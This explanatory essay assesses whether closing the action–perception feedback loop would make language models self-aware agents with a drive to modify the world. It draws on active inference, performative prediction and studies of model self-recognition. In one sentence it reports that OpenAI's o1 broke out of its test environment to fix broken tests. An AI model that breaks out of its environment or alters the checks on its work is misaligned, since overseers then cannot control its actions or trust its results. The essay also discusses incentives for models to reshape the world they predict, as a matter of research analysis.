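# Does closing the action–perception loop turn language models into agents?

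## The 2023 argument and the ideas behind it

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience about how organisms perceive and act. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between prediction and input. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn by reducing a mismatch between predicted and actual input, although their input is text. In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov argued that an LLM already fits the theory, except that it receives very little input about the effects of its outputs on the world. They expected this gap to close, and predicted that the models would then become more self-aware and more inclined to change the world.

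Kulveit and Rose Hadshar had published a first version of the argument in an April 2023 forum post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*. Kulveit defended it again in Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). The conclusion became stronger over time.

### Tools, parrots and simulators

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous amount of text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that is rewarded. The weights normally don't change when people use the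 finished model. The software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

The simplest view is that such a system is a tool. It does nothing until someone types a request, and any aims belong to its users and developers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, disputes this view by citing OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

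Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) were more skeptical in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. People who talk to each other have intentions and a picture of what the listener knows. The training text contains only the words, so on the paper's account a model has nothing to learn meaning from. They called such a model a stochastic parrot because it stitches together word sequences according to how such sequences usually combine. Bender kept to this view in a later lecture, telling the audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance" (The Student Life, *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). If Bender is right, Kulveit's argument fails at the start, because the network contains no model of the world for the theory to describe. The 2021 paper also contains an early description of the feedback that Kulveit cares about. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that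 people would spread machine-written text and that later models would train on it. They worried that stereotypes would grow stronger with each round, but did not think of the process as action.

Kulveit started from the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022. A network that can continue any text must be able to continue the speech of a scheming villain or a bored physicist, so characters with goals turn up in its output. On this view the goals belong to the characters. The network carries each character forward a step at a time, regardless of which one succeeds, roughly as the laws of physics do with people and rocks, and the characters vanish when the scene changes. Kulveit and Hadshar found it hard to name any deep difference between a simulator and what neuroscientists call a generative model. The differences they did find lie outside the model itself. A simulator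 in janus's sense does not act on the world, and it learns in a separate phase before anyone uses it, whereas a brain acts and learns all the time.

### Active inference

According to predictive processing, the brain runs a generative model, a model that can produce the sensory input the brain expects, and the senses mainly send back the prediction error. In the older picture of perception, the brain instead builds more and more abstract representations from the signal that reaches the eye. Active inference adds that the same machinery produces movement. Kulveit considers the claim about perception fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and the claim about action less so. Kulveit is also unsure about attempts by Karl Friston, the theory's best-known founder, to extend it to all living things.

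Kulveit gives the example of a person who predicts that in a few seconds they will be holding a cup of tea. Their hand is empty, so the prediction and the sensation disagree. They can remove the error by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup. On this theory, picking up the cup involves "inference" because the brain works out the movement by estimating where the muscles are most likely to be, given that the hand will be holding the cup. It then fills in the movement in finer and finer detail, down to individual muscle fibres.

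Filan objected that the brain must treat the eye and the hand differently, because people should revise their beliefs to fit the world but change the world to fit their desires. Kulveit agreed, but placed the difference at the edge of the body. Muscles that could not contract would be sense organs that only report how stretched they are. If they could contract a little whenever the report fell short of the brain's prediction, say 0.6 instead of 0.75, they would become actuators, and most of the machinery further in could stay the same. This is the important part of the theory for language models because, if Kulveit is right, a system built only to predict could start to act without being redesigned internally.

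The quantity that perception and action both reduce is the variational free energy, $F$. Apart from small differences of notation, *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives it as

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\,\big] \; - \; \ln p(o)$$

Here $o$ is an observation and $s$ is the hidden state of the world that caused it. The generative model $p$ assigns the observation a probability $p(o)$, and applying Bayes' rule to the model gives $p(s \mid o)$, the probability of the hidden state given the observation. The system's actual belief about the hidden state is $q(s)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $q(s)$ is from $p(s \mid o)$. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The last term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprise, which is large when the model assigns the observation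 a low probability ($\ln$ is the natural logarithm).

In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015), perception minimises this quantity over the brain's internal states, and action minimises it over the brain's actions. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) matches each process to a term in the quantity. Perception reduces the divergence by changing the belief $q$, while action reduces the surprise by changing what the system observes.

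In an example with invented numbers, the model assigns a 90% probability to the hand holding the cup, and touch is correct 95% of the time. Touch then indicates that the hand is empty.

| What happens | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief stays at 90% | 0.74 | 1.97 | 2.70 |
| Perception: the belief falls to 32%, as Bayes' rule requires | 0 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Action: the hand grasps the cup, and the belief then follows the new report | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
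| Learning: the model comes to give "holding the cup" only 10%, and the belief follows | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Perception alone cannot remove the surprise. Kirchhoff and colleagues' matching is slightly oversimplified, since a new observation changes the Bayesian answer and therefore the divergence. The last two rows matter most because grasping the cup and no longer expecting it lead to exactly the same free energy, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer changing the world to changing the model.

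Proponents of active inference use fixed priors, which are predictions that don't change with evidence, to explain why an agent acts instead of revising its prediction. Kulveit, who dislikes the term, gives body temperature as the standard case. If a brain could learn to expect a cold body, it would have no reason to warm it up. On this account, evolution has fixed the expectation, so the error persists until the person acts to correct it. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, call the same device a preference prior, a probability distribution over the states that the agent would prefer to be in. A person whose temperature drops to 35°C is "surprised" in the sense that the prior gives that state a low probability. Ordinary goals can then develop from a few fixed priors. Someone who has learned what ten degrees feels like comes to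 expect to be wearing a jacket when they go out, and the expectation makes them pick one up. Kulveit says that without any fixed priors, the system would by default just try to make its surroundings more predictable.

Applying this to a language model also requires a boundary between the model and the world. The theory defines that boundary with a Markov blanket, the set of states that separates a system's inside from its outside. The blanket has sensory states, through which the world affects the system, and active states, through which the system affects the world. Once the blanket's states are known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. A brain's blanket consists of the sense organs and the muscles. Kulveit and colleagues propose that an LLM's outputs are its active states and that the text reaching its training data supplies its sensory states. Identifying a blanket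 proves little by itself, since Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that even coupled pendulums have one.

### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An LLM has a generative model, which pretraining fits by reducing prediction error.
2. Its outputs are actions, because they change the world that its input comes from.
3. The effects of these actions mostly do not return to the model, or return slowly.
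4. Commercial incentives will lead developers to close this gap.
5. When the gap closes, the model becomes more self-aware and tends to change the world to fit its predictions.

Kulveit and colleagues support the first premise by arguing that language reflects the world, so a network that predicts language well enough must also learn a good deal about the world. They cite experiments that found such internal world models. They also offer an explanation of hallucination, in which LLMs state falsehoods as fact. They compare an LLM to a person whose only sensory input is overheard conversation, and who is switched every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. On hearing that a woman has drawn her sword, this listener could not tell whether the conversation was about history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and would have to treat all three as possible. This is a good explanation,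 but the simulator view leads to the same expectation, so it does not favour active inference in particular.

Alec Tschantz, who works on active inference and co-wrote *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior* with Friston and Salvatori, raised a more technical objection in a comment on the post. Tschantz pointed out that a system that outputs probabilities differs from one whose internal states encode a probability distribution. Most active inference models do the latter, and it is not obvious that LLMs do. An LLM outputs a distribution over the next token, which is an observation, so its training loss on a token is the surprise, $-\ln p(o)$. The formula's belief about hidden causes, $q(s)$, does not appear in that loss. It may exist implicitly in the network's activations, and Tschantz acknowledged that there are some arguments for this. The evidence for internal world models supports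 the possibility, but a network can carry information about the world without holding it as a belief that it updates by anything like Bayes' rule.

An older disagreement also lies behind this premise. The neuroscientist Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argued that organisms acquire their generative models by acting on the world with a purpose, and that this gives meaning to what they learn later. Kulveit and colleagues answered that this difference between organisms and language models may mostly disappear once feedback gets tighter. They were making a forecast about later models and conceding that the difference still held for those of 2023.

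The second premise rests on four causal paths from output to world:

- People put text from an LLM directly on web pages.
- Users ask for plans and carry them out.
- Other software takes the output as its input, with the LLM serving as glue between programs.
- People who learn a concept from an LLM think differently afterwards.

On this account, every token in a conversation is a "micro-action", and together these tokens alter the public text on which later models train. Model outputs certainly do affect the world in this way, and Kulveit and Hadshar called this part of their case "borderline obvious". But this is a weak sense of "action", since a printed almanac also changes what people do and what they write the next year. The premise establishes that outputs have effects, but not that anything steers those effects, which the rest of the argument has to show.

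An almanac lacks feedback, and according to the third premise LLMs mostly lacked it too. When Kulveit moves a hand, the view changes at once. In 2023 a new generation of a model came out about once a year, and little of what its predecessor had done after release was included in its training. Models did get feedback within a single conversation, but it didn't change their weights. Kulveit and colleagues add that feedback between generations counts as one system perceiving its own actions only if successive models are similar enough for the later one to identify with the earlier. They list several ways the loop might tighten, including machine-written web pages in the training data and continuous learning from users.

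Kulveit and colleagues see a commercial reason to tighten the loop, since customers want models that adapt quickly to new information and act independently. The title of the April post echoes Gwern's older essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues on economic grounds that tools will lose out to agents in both action and intelligence. The incentive to sell agents looks real, but it is less clear that it is an incentive to close the loop in the sense the argument requires. A company could train a very large predictor on static data, wrap it in software that takes actions, and never feed the results of those actions back into training.

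The fourth premise also fits awkwardly with the paper's ending. There Kulveit and colleagues say that the drive to modify the world would arise "without intentional effort to make the models more agent-like", yet one of their reasons for expecting the loop to close is that developers want agent-like models. Both statements can be true if developers want independent models and get the drive as a by-product. But then anyone who finds a goal-directed model has to work out whether the feedback or the developers made it goal-directed.

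The fifth premise contains two predictions, one of them about self-awareness. To illustrate it, Kulveit and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help this person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would work much faster. Filan replied that the person could also look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that there are ways to do it without acting, but thought them slower and less reliable.

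The post illustrates its prediction about changing the world with an example. A computation inside a GPT model produces a very good explanation of a formula. Many people learn the explanation from ChatGPT, and it spreads into papers and blogs. The next model trains on that text, and if it has or develops the same computation, training reinforces it because it now predicts the text well. This happens without anyone rewarding the model for being persuasive. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that, over many rounds, training would select the computations that had shifted the world's text towards what they predict. They labelled this part of the post speculative, and it depends on whether training favours a computation for its effect on the world.

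### How strong is the conclusion?

In the April post, Kulveit and Hadshar call the outcome an "emergent control loop" between the generative model and the world. They write that GPT need not "want" anything and that none of the dynamics requires intentions or instrumental goals. They recommend thinking of a dynamical system in which the model and the world move towards each other. They also note that the loop closes outside the AI.

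By November the outcome had become a "drive to modify the world". This is a stronger claim, because a drive is a property of the model, whereas a control loop is a property of the model and its surroundings together. Kulveit and colleagues get from the control loop to the drive mostly by relying on active inference, which is a theory of agency, so a system that fits it, loop included, should behave as an agent. This step depends on how well the model fits the theory, so Tschantz's objection weakens it more than it weakens the April version, which could survive without any $q(s)$.

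In the 2024 interview, Kulveit went further and said that the more information flows through the loop, the more the result is "basically an agent". Kulveit argued that the purely predictive state is unstable and that a system that starts there will drift out of it. The April post had called this state only "somewhat" unstable. In the interview, Kulveit used "agent" to mean a system that can be described briefly and efficiently in terms of its goals, as in "the cat is chasing the mouse". A loop that steadily pulled the world in one direction might fit this definition without having anything like a human desire.

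The direction in which it would pull is a separate question. Filan pointed out that pretraining seems to have no counterpart to fixed priors, and Kulveit agreed. A purely pretrained model might move the world slightly closer to what it had learned, but it has no fixed expectation like the one humans have about body temperature. Post-training comes closer, since it tries to fix the model's expectations about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these expectations go very deep, given that people can strip the safety training from a very large model for under a hundred dollars. Kulveit largely agreed, saying that a human brain builds its whole model of the world around its fixed priors from birth, whereas developers train the predictor first and patch it afterwards.

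Kulveit had a practical reason for making the argument. The simulator view had become popular among people who work on AI safety, and at least some of them had begun to derive safety properties from it. For instance, if a model is indifferent to the effects of its outputs, its operators can end a run or replace one character with another and expect no resistance from the model itself. People who reason this way assume that the model remains a simulator after millions of people start using it.

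## Which feedback loops exist, and whether models recognise their own output

A language model in use already receives feedback, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input. When the model searches the web or runs a program, the results also enter its input, usually through code called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as looping through reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. Both kinds of feedback belong to a context loop, which happens within one run and leaves the weights unchanged. In a training loop, the effects of a deployed model's outputs enter the training of that model or its successor, and the weights change.

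The 2023 argument by Kulveit and colleagues is about the training loop. They accepted that web search, reinforcement learning and learning within a conversation can each give a "minimal version" of closure, but they did not count these as full closure, because nothing the model does after release feeds into its later training. By this standard, a coding agent that spends ten hours running tests and reading the results still has only the minimal version.

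Filan suggested to Kulveit that ordinary sampling already closes the loop, since the model "acts" by producing a token and then perceives it. Kulveit partly agreed that the loop closes while the model is running, but compared it to a short-term memory that is never stored. Pretraining is far larger, produces most of a model's deep abstractions, and contains no loop. Kulveit guessed, calling the idea "super speculative", that a system trained only on perception has trouble getting cause and effect right and can't easily learn it later.

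The objection seems stronger than this reply allows. When a person grasps a cup, their belief changes but their generative model can stay the same, and active inference still counts this as a complete cycle of action and perception. The context loop has the same form, with fixed weights in the role of the generative model. The argument that the training loop is necessary therefore depends more on Kulveit's guess about pretraining than on active inference.

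### Three routes back into training

Kulveit and colleagues named three ways a released model's behaviour can reach later training, from loosest to tightest. People can publish its outputs on the web, where they enter the next model's data unless the developer filters them out. The developer can fine-tune later versions on users' conversations. The model can also learn continuously from its outputs and users' responses. They call a loop tighter when the delay is shorter, when the next version keeps more of the previous version's weights, and when the interactions make up a larger share of the training data.

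The first route probably affects how models identify themselves. Kulveit told Filan that most LLMs trained on web text would by default take themselves for ChatGPT or another OpenAI model. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, with some making more than one claim. The paper takes this as a sign that text from these companies dominates fine-tuning data. The cause could equally be deliberate training on a rival's outputs or careless collection of web pages. Either way, a ByteDance model that claims to come from OpenAI has probably learned from another company's model. This loop runs through the whole population of models, and each model produced only part of the output that returns to it.

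Anthropic's terms have allowed the second route by default since 8 October 2025, for coding sessions as well as chats, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Before that, Anthropic trained on people's chats only if they had opted in, whereas now they have to opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic keeps data for five years if people allow training and for 30 days if they don't (*Updates to our consumer terms*). The coding sessions matter more for Kulveit's argument, because they can record what happened after the model acted, such as whether the program ran. How tight this makes the loop depends on how much of the training data comes from such sessions.

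Developers also train models on their own tool-using runs before release. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used reinforcement learning to train the model described in *Composer* on software tasks in large codebases. During training, the model had the real product's search and editing tools. Kulveit and colleagues would class this as minimal closure because it happens before deployment. That seems too strict for the prediction about self-awareness, since such a run exposes a model very directly to the consequences of its actions, though with little involvement from people.

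Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, a post from March 2026, describes the nearest thing to the third route. Cursor argued that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. It therefore turns live users' interactions with Composer into a training signal and produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. Kulveit and colleagues imagined generations about a year apart, so the delay is about 1,750 times shorter. Consecutive checkpoints presumably also share nearly all their weights. The loop is probably still loose on the third measure, because the interactions come on top of a huge amount of pretraining text. Cursor also trains on reward, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about prediction error.

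Even so, the forecast that developers would tighten the loop has held up well. In 2023 the third route was a suggestion for the near future, and within three years a company was running something close to it on a commercial product.

### Why feedback alone does not make a predictor competent

A system can receive all the feedback it needs and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that include the box the expert opened and its contents, but not what the expert knew.

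As a spectator the model does fine. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has chosen, it correctly predicts the prize. But suppose the model has to choose. It knows nothing about the boxes, so it samples one at random, say box 1, and then treats that choice as it would treat the expert's. Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box opened. Bayes' rule gives

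$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

where the 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or in box 2. The model is now certain of the prize, and it would have been just as certain had it picked box 2. The true chance is 1/2.

The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. The choice came from a random draw inside the model and carries no information about the boxes, so the model leaves out the factor for how likely the expert was to make it. Only the prior remains:

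$$P(\theta=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\tfrac12$$

Once the box is open, its contents count as evidence. Ortega and colleagues write that one cannot learn from one's own actions, "but only from their effects".

Looking inside the box ends the delusion in this game, but their second example is more worrying because the delusion can survive feedback. A slot machine has five arms. The best pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. A model trained on the expert might pull arm 3 first and win nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability that arm 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because the supposed evidence that the expert chose arm 3 outweighs the loss. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty pulls.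 Two of the three runs that treated pulls as the expert's settled on a wrong arm. All three runs that treated pulls as interventions ended up choosing the best arm almost every time. The context loop was closed in both versions, since every pull and payout returned as input.

A language model can make the same mistake when it writes a confident falsehood. The falsehood joins the context, and a pure predictor treats it as evidence about what comes next. Kulveit compared this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people feel that someone else is moving their hands. The 2023 paper suggested separating a model's completions from its users' input, much as Ortega and colleagues had proposed. Training can reinforce the mistake, as Ortega and colleagues pointed out. If a model's text enters a web corpus, relearning from that corpus only confirms the model's delusions. The first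 of Kulveit's routes could therefore make the system less competent even as it closes the loop.

The problem shrinks when observations reveal the hidden information, as an error message often does. Reinforcement learning gives the correct update because it treats actions as choices from outside the probability model. For models that learn by imitation, Ortega and colleagues proposed letting the model act while an expert shows what they would have done at each step. The expert must be available throughout training, because recorded demonstrations don't show what the expert would do after an action they never took.

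### Whether models can tell which text is theirs

A system can treat its outputs as interventions only if it can tell them apart from its inputs. In animals, the motor system sends the senses a copy of each command, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something loosely similar in language models. They measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when a model is sure of what comes next. They had Llama 3.1 70B process answers to 20 prompts, some that it had written and some from four other models. The post-trained version had clearly lower entropy on its own answers, while the pretrained version showed no such gap. All five models showed the gap when each was tested as the reader, so the cause is not that one model writes unusually predictable text. There was essentially no effect in models of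 about two billion parameters, and the effect was largest at about 70 billion.

The difference between pretrained and post-trained models fits Kulveit's view that a system which only perceives doesn't need a model of itself, but the order in which the effect appeared fits less well. G. and Lindsey followed OLMo 3 32B, whose developer provides checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, and only in text marked as the assistant's. It spread to other text after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two given answers. Reinforcement learning then widened it modestly. The first two methods don't require a model to train on its own outputs, so recognition came before that kind of feedback. G. and Lindsey found this surprising. One explanation they offer is that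 post-training makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its own text becomes less surprising to it, and this lowers its uncertainty further. If so, the effect may require very little that could be called a self.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested something closer to the copied motor command. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply as if the model had written it. In the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted an internal representation of bread before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model compares the text with its own earlier internal state. The ability is unreliable. In a related experiment, the model noticed and named an inserted concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best settings.

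These abilities vary with post-training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), preference training raised a pretrained Gemma model's discrimination score to at most 4.6%, while the official post-trained version scored 38.2%.

Models do much worse at recognising their own text when they see it without its original context. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of them had written a passage, and they scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compared 15 models as detectors of machine-written text. Four were significantly better at detecting their own text than that of other models from the same generation, but models had no general advantage on their own text. A model's own writing can evidently affect its probabilities even when the model can't identify who wrote it.

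### Testing the self-awareness prediction

Kulveit's prediction goes beyond recognising text. He said that a model that has read many conversations between people and LLMs can more easily work out, during a run, that it is probably the LLM, even if it took part in none of those conversations. This is similar to Filan's alternative in the security-camera example, where a person finds themselves in the footage by looking for the desk with the monitors instead of using the quicker method of waving a hand.

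What models say about their identity seems to come largely from text, and it is often wrong. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial conversations to get models to misstate who made them, and found that most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In *CAPTA* (2026), models correctly identified themselves as the exact model in only 8.0% of responses, although an outsider could tell 25 models apart with 99% accuracy by asking ten well-chosen questions.

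The main counter-evidence is in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), where four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named their model family correctly in 314 of 320 trials. But a correct name is weak evidence of self-awareness, because developers can train it in or put it in the prompt. They may be able to make a model identify with its successors in the same ways, which Kulveit and colleagues made a condition of the training loop. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on different meanings of "I", including the weights, a single running instance, and the model family with its successors.

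Predicting their own behaviour is a harder test for models. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. After fine-tuning on examples of its own behaviour, it reached 49.4% on datasets it had not trained on. Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B's behaviour from the same kind of examples that Llama had trained on. Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. This is good evidence that Llama used information the examples did not contain. The method failed on longer outputs such as stories.

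*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tested metacognition through models' choices instead of their self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, so it does best by delegating the questions it would get wrong. Across 17 models, the partial correlation between these choices and the model's own knowledge or uncertainty was at most about 0.3 to 0.5, after controlling for how hard the questions looked.

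In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and must give a different one. It can do this reliably only by anticipating what it would have said. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both question sets in a way that Ackerman could not explain by another strategy. In an earlier report on the game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, GPT-4.1's new answer was its original second choice 57% of the time on one set and 71% on the other, as one would expect if the model could tell which answer to avoid.

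The most sceptical result comes from Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how 12 model configurations behaved in nine evaluations. One evaluation, for example, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when a user pushes back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates.

| What the prediction used | Correlation with behaviour |
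|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on itself, with its own measured record | +0.19 |
| A separate model, with the same record | +0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | +0.35 |

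The models seem to have a general theory of how AI assistants behave but little information about how they differ from one another. Larger models did not clearly do better. In the second and third rows, which are relevant to the context loop, giving a model the record of its past behaviour helped, but an outsider with the same record did better, so the useful information was in the record.

The prediction is about how tight the loop is, and none of these studies varies that. G. and Lindsey compared training stages, but these differ in data and method as well as in feedback. The fine-tuning experiments come closest, because they train a model on its own behaviour once and compare it before and after. Binder and colleagues' gain supports Kulveit in a narrow sense. Blandfort and Pawar also got gains from fine-tuning, but these did not transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour, and the training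 changed the behaviour that the model was learning to predict, so the model ended up partly describing its earlier self. Frequent updates might reduce that lag, or they might keep changing the behaviour to be predicted, and a single round of training can't show which. A direct test would train some copies of a model on the results of their own actions and others on the results of another model's, with different delays between updates. Cursor's five-hour checkpoints would be an obvious place to try it.

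## Whether prediction training rewards changing the world

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* suggests that training will select computations whose outputs have spread into the next training set, such as ChatGPT's explanation of a formula. But that text already exists when the next training run starts, and the algorithm raises the explanation's probability because the explanation is in the training set. It would do the same for an explanation that had spread from a popular textbook, because no term in the calculation rewards a computation for having caused the text.

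Some selection happens through people, who repeat part of what a model tells them and forget the rest. Mostly the repeated part reaches the next training set. *Technohybridism* (2026) calls this an open social loop, in which machine-written material persists only if people or institutions let it through. This loop favours explanations that people like to repeat, but not particularly computations that make the world easier to predict. The prediction that models will develop a drive to change the world depends on selection for something more like those computations.

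### What retraining settles on

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the mathematics of predictions that change the distribution of the outcomes they predict. One of their examples is a bank that expects an applicant to default, charges a higher interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on a data point $z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The performative risk is

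$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, because the model determines both the predictions and the data that test them. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, $\theta_{PS}$, meets a different condition:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

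It is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

The two can be far apart. Suppose that 30% of new articles about the formula would use the explanation without any model, and that a higher forecast from the model leads more authors to use it, so that a forecast of $q$ makes the probability $0.3+0.5q$. The loss is the squared error, $(y-q)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the article uses the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. On any fixed set of articles, the best forecast is the observed frequency, so each retraining sets $q$ to the frequency that the previous forecast produced. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, converging to 0.6.

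| Forecast | Probability of the event | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting point) | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 (stable point) | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 1 (optimal point) | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Once the forecast's influence is included, the expected loss is $0.3-0.1q$, which is lowest at $q=1$. A forecaster that accounted for its own influence would therefore forecast 1, even though the event would then happen only 80% of the time. The overconfidence reduces the expected loss because it makes the outcome more predictable. Retraining doesn't reach this forecast, and would move away from it even if it started there. After 1, the next forecasts would be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, approaching 0.6.

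Language models train on surprise, $-\ln p(o)$, instead of squared error, but this changes little. The stable forecast is still 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.673, while the forecast that minimizes expected loss is about 0.82, with a loss of 0.638.

So the model's forecast is true partly because of the model's own influence, which accounts for half of the 0.6. This influence on the world is real, and it fits the "emergent control loop" of the April 2023 post fairly well. But retraining has not steered towards the easiest world to predict, because it never compares the worlds that different forecasts would produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding the optimal point usually requires exploring how the data respond to the whole range of possible models. Checking for stability requires only a single model and the data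 it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the model affects the data only weakly. The loss of a large neural network is not convex in its weights, so this guarantee does not cover it, and a real loop could have several stable points or none.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines strong influence by the model. The "stable signal" is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, which is 0.3 in the example. With a feedback strength of 0.5, Hardt's formula gives a stable point of $0.3/(1-0.5)=0.6$. A rival explanation with a signal of 0.2 would settle at 0.4, so the feedback doubles both numbers and keeps their order. At a feedback strength of 1 or more, plain retraining no longer converges, but Hardt proved that it does with a large enough penalty on large predictions.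 If a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

This counts against the idea that a model moves the world towards whatever it happened to believe at first. However, the ranking result requires the model to influence every item about equally. Hardt's own extension of the result shows that when influence is unequal, the stable point can differ from the signal.

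### When something selects among learners

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for improving its performance by changing the world, but a second process on top of it might. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran an early test of this with very small learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it, even though the behaviour it favours would improve performance.

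In one supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops being random at the next step. The learner can therefore make a worse prediction now to make a later one easier. Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods almost never did this, so they passed the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and slightly changes every learner's settings. Learners that happen to have made their world easier score better and get copied. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, even though the loss function hadn't changed.

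The second test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. Training counts only the current reward, so the agent should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. The outer loop again often produced cooperation.

Cooperation did not always require an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, had no outer loop and was set to count only the current reward, yet in 3 of 5 runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the reward for the earlier move arrives during the current one, and the algorithm credits it to the current move. This shows that a short-sighted objective does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.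 However, the result comes from reinforcement learning, and the supervised learner without an outer loop showed nothing similar.

In a simulated news service, a small network predicted which article each user would click. By design, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often, so some drift in interests and in the mix of users was inevitable. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that a network has to predict fairly well before the incentive to change users has any effect.

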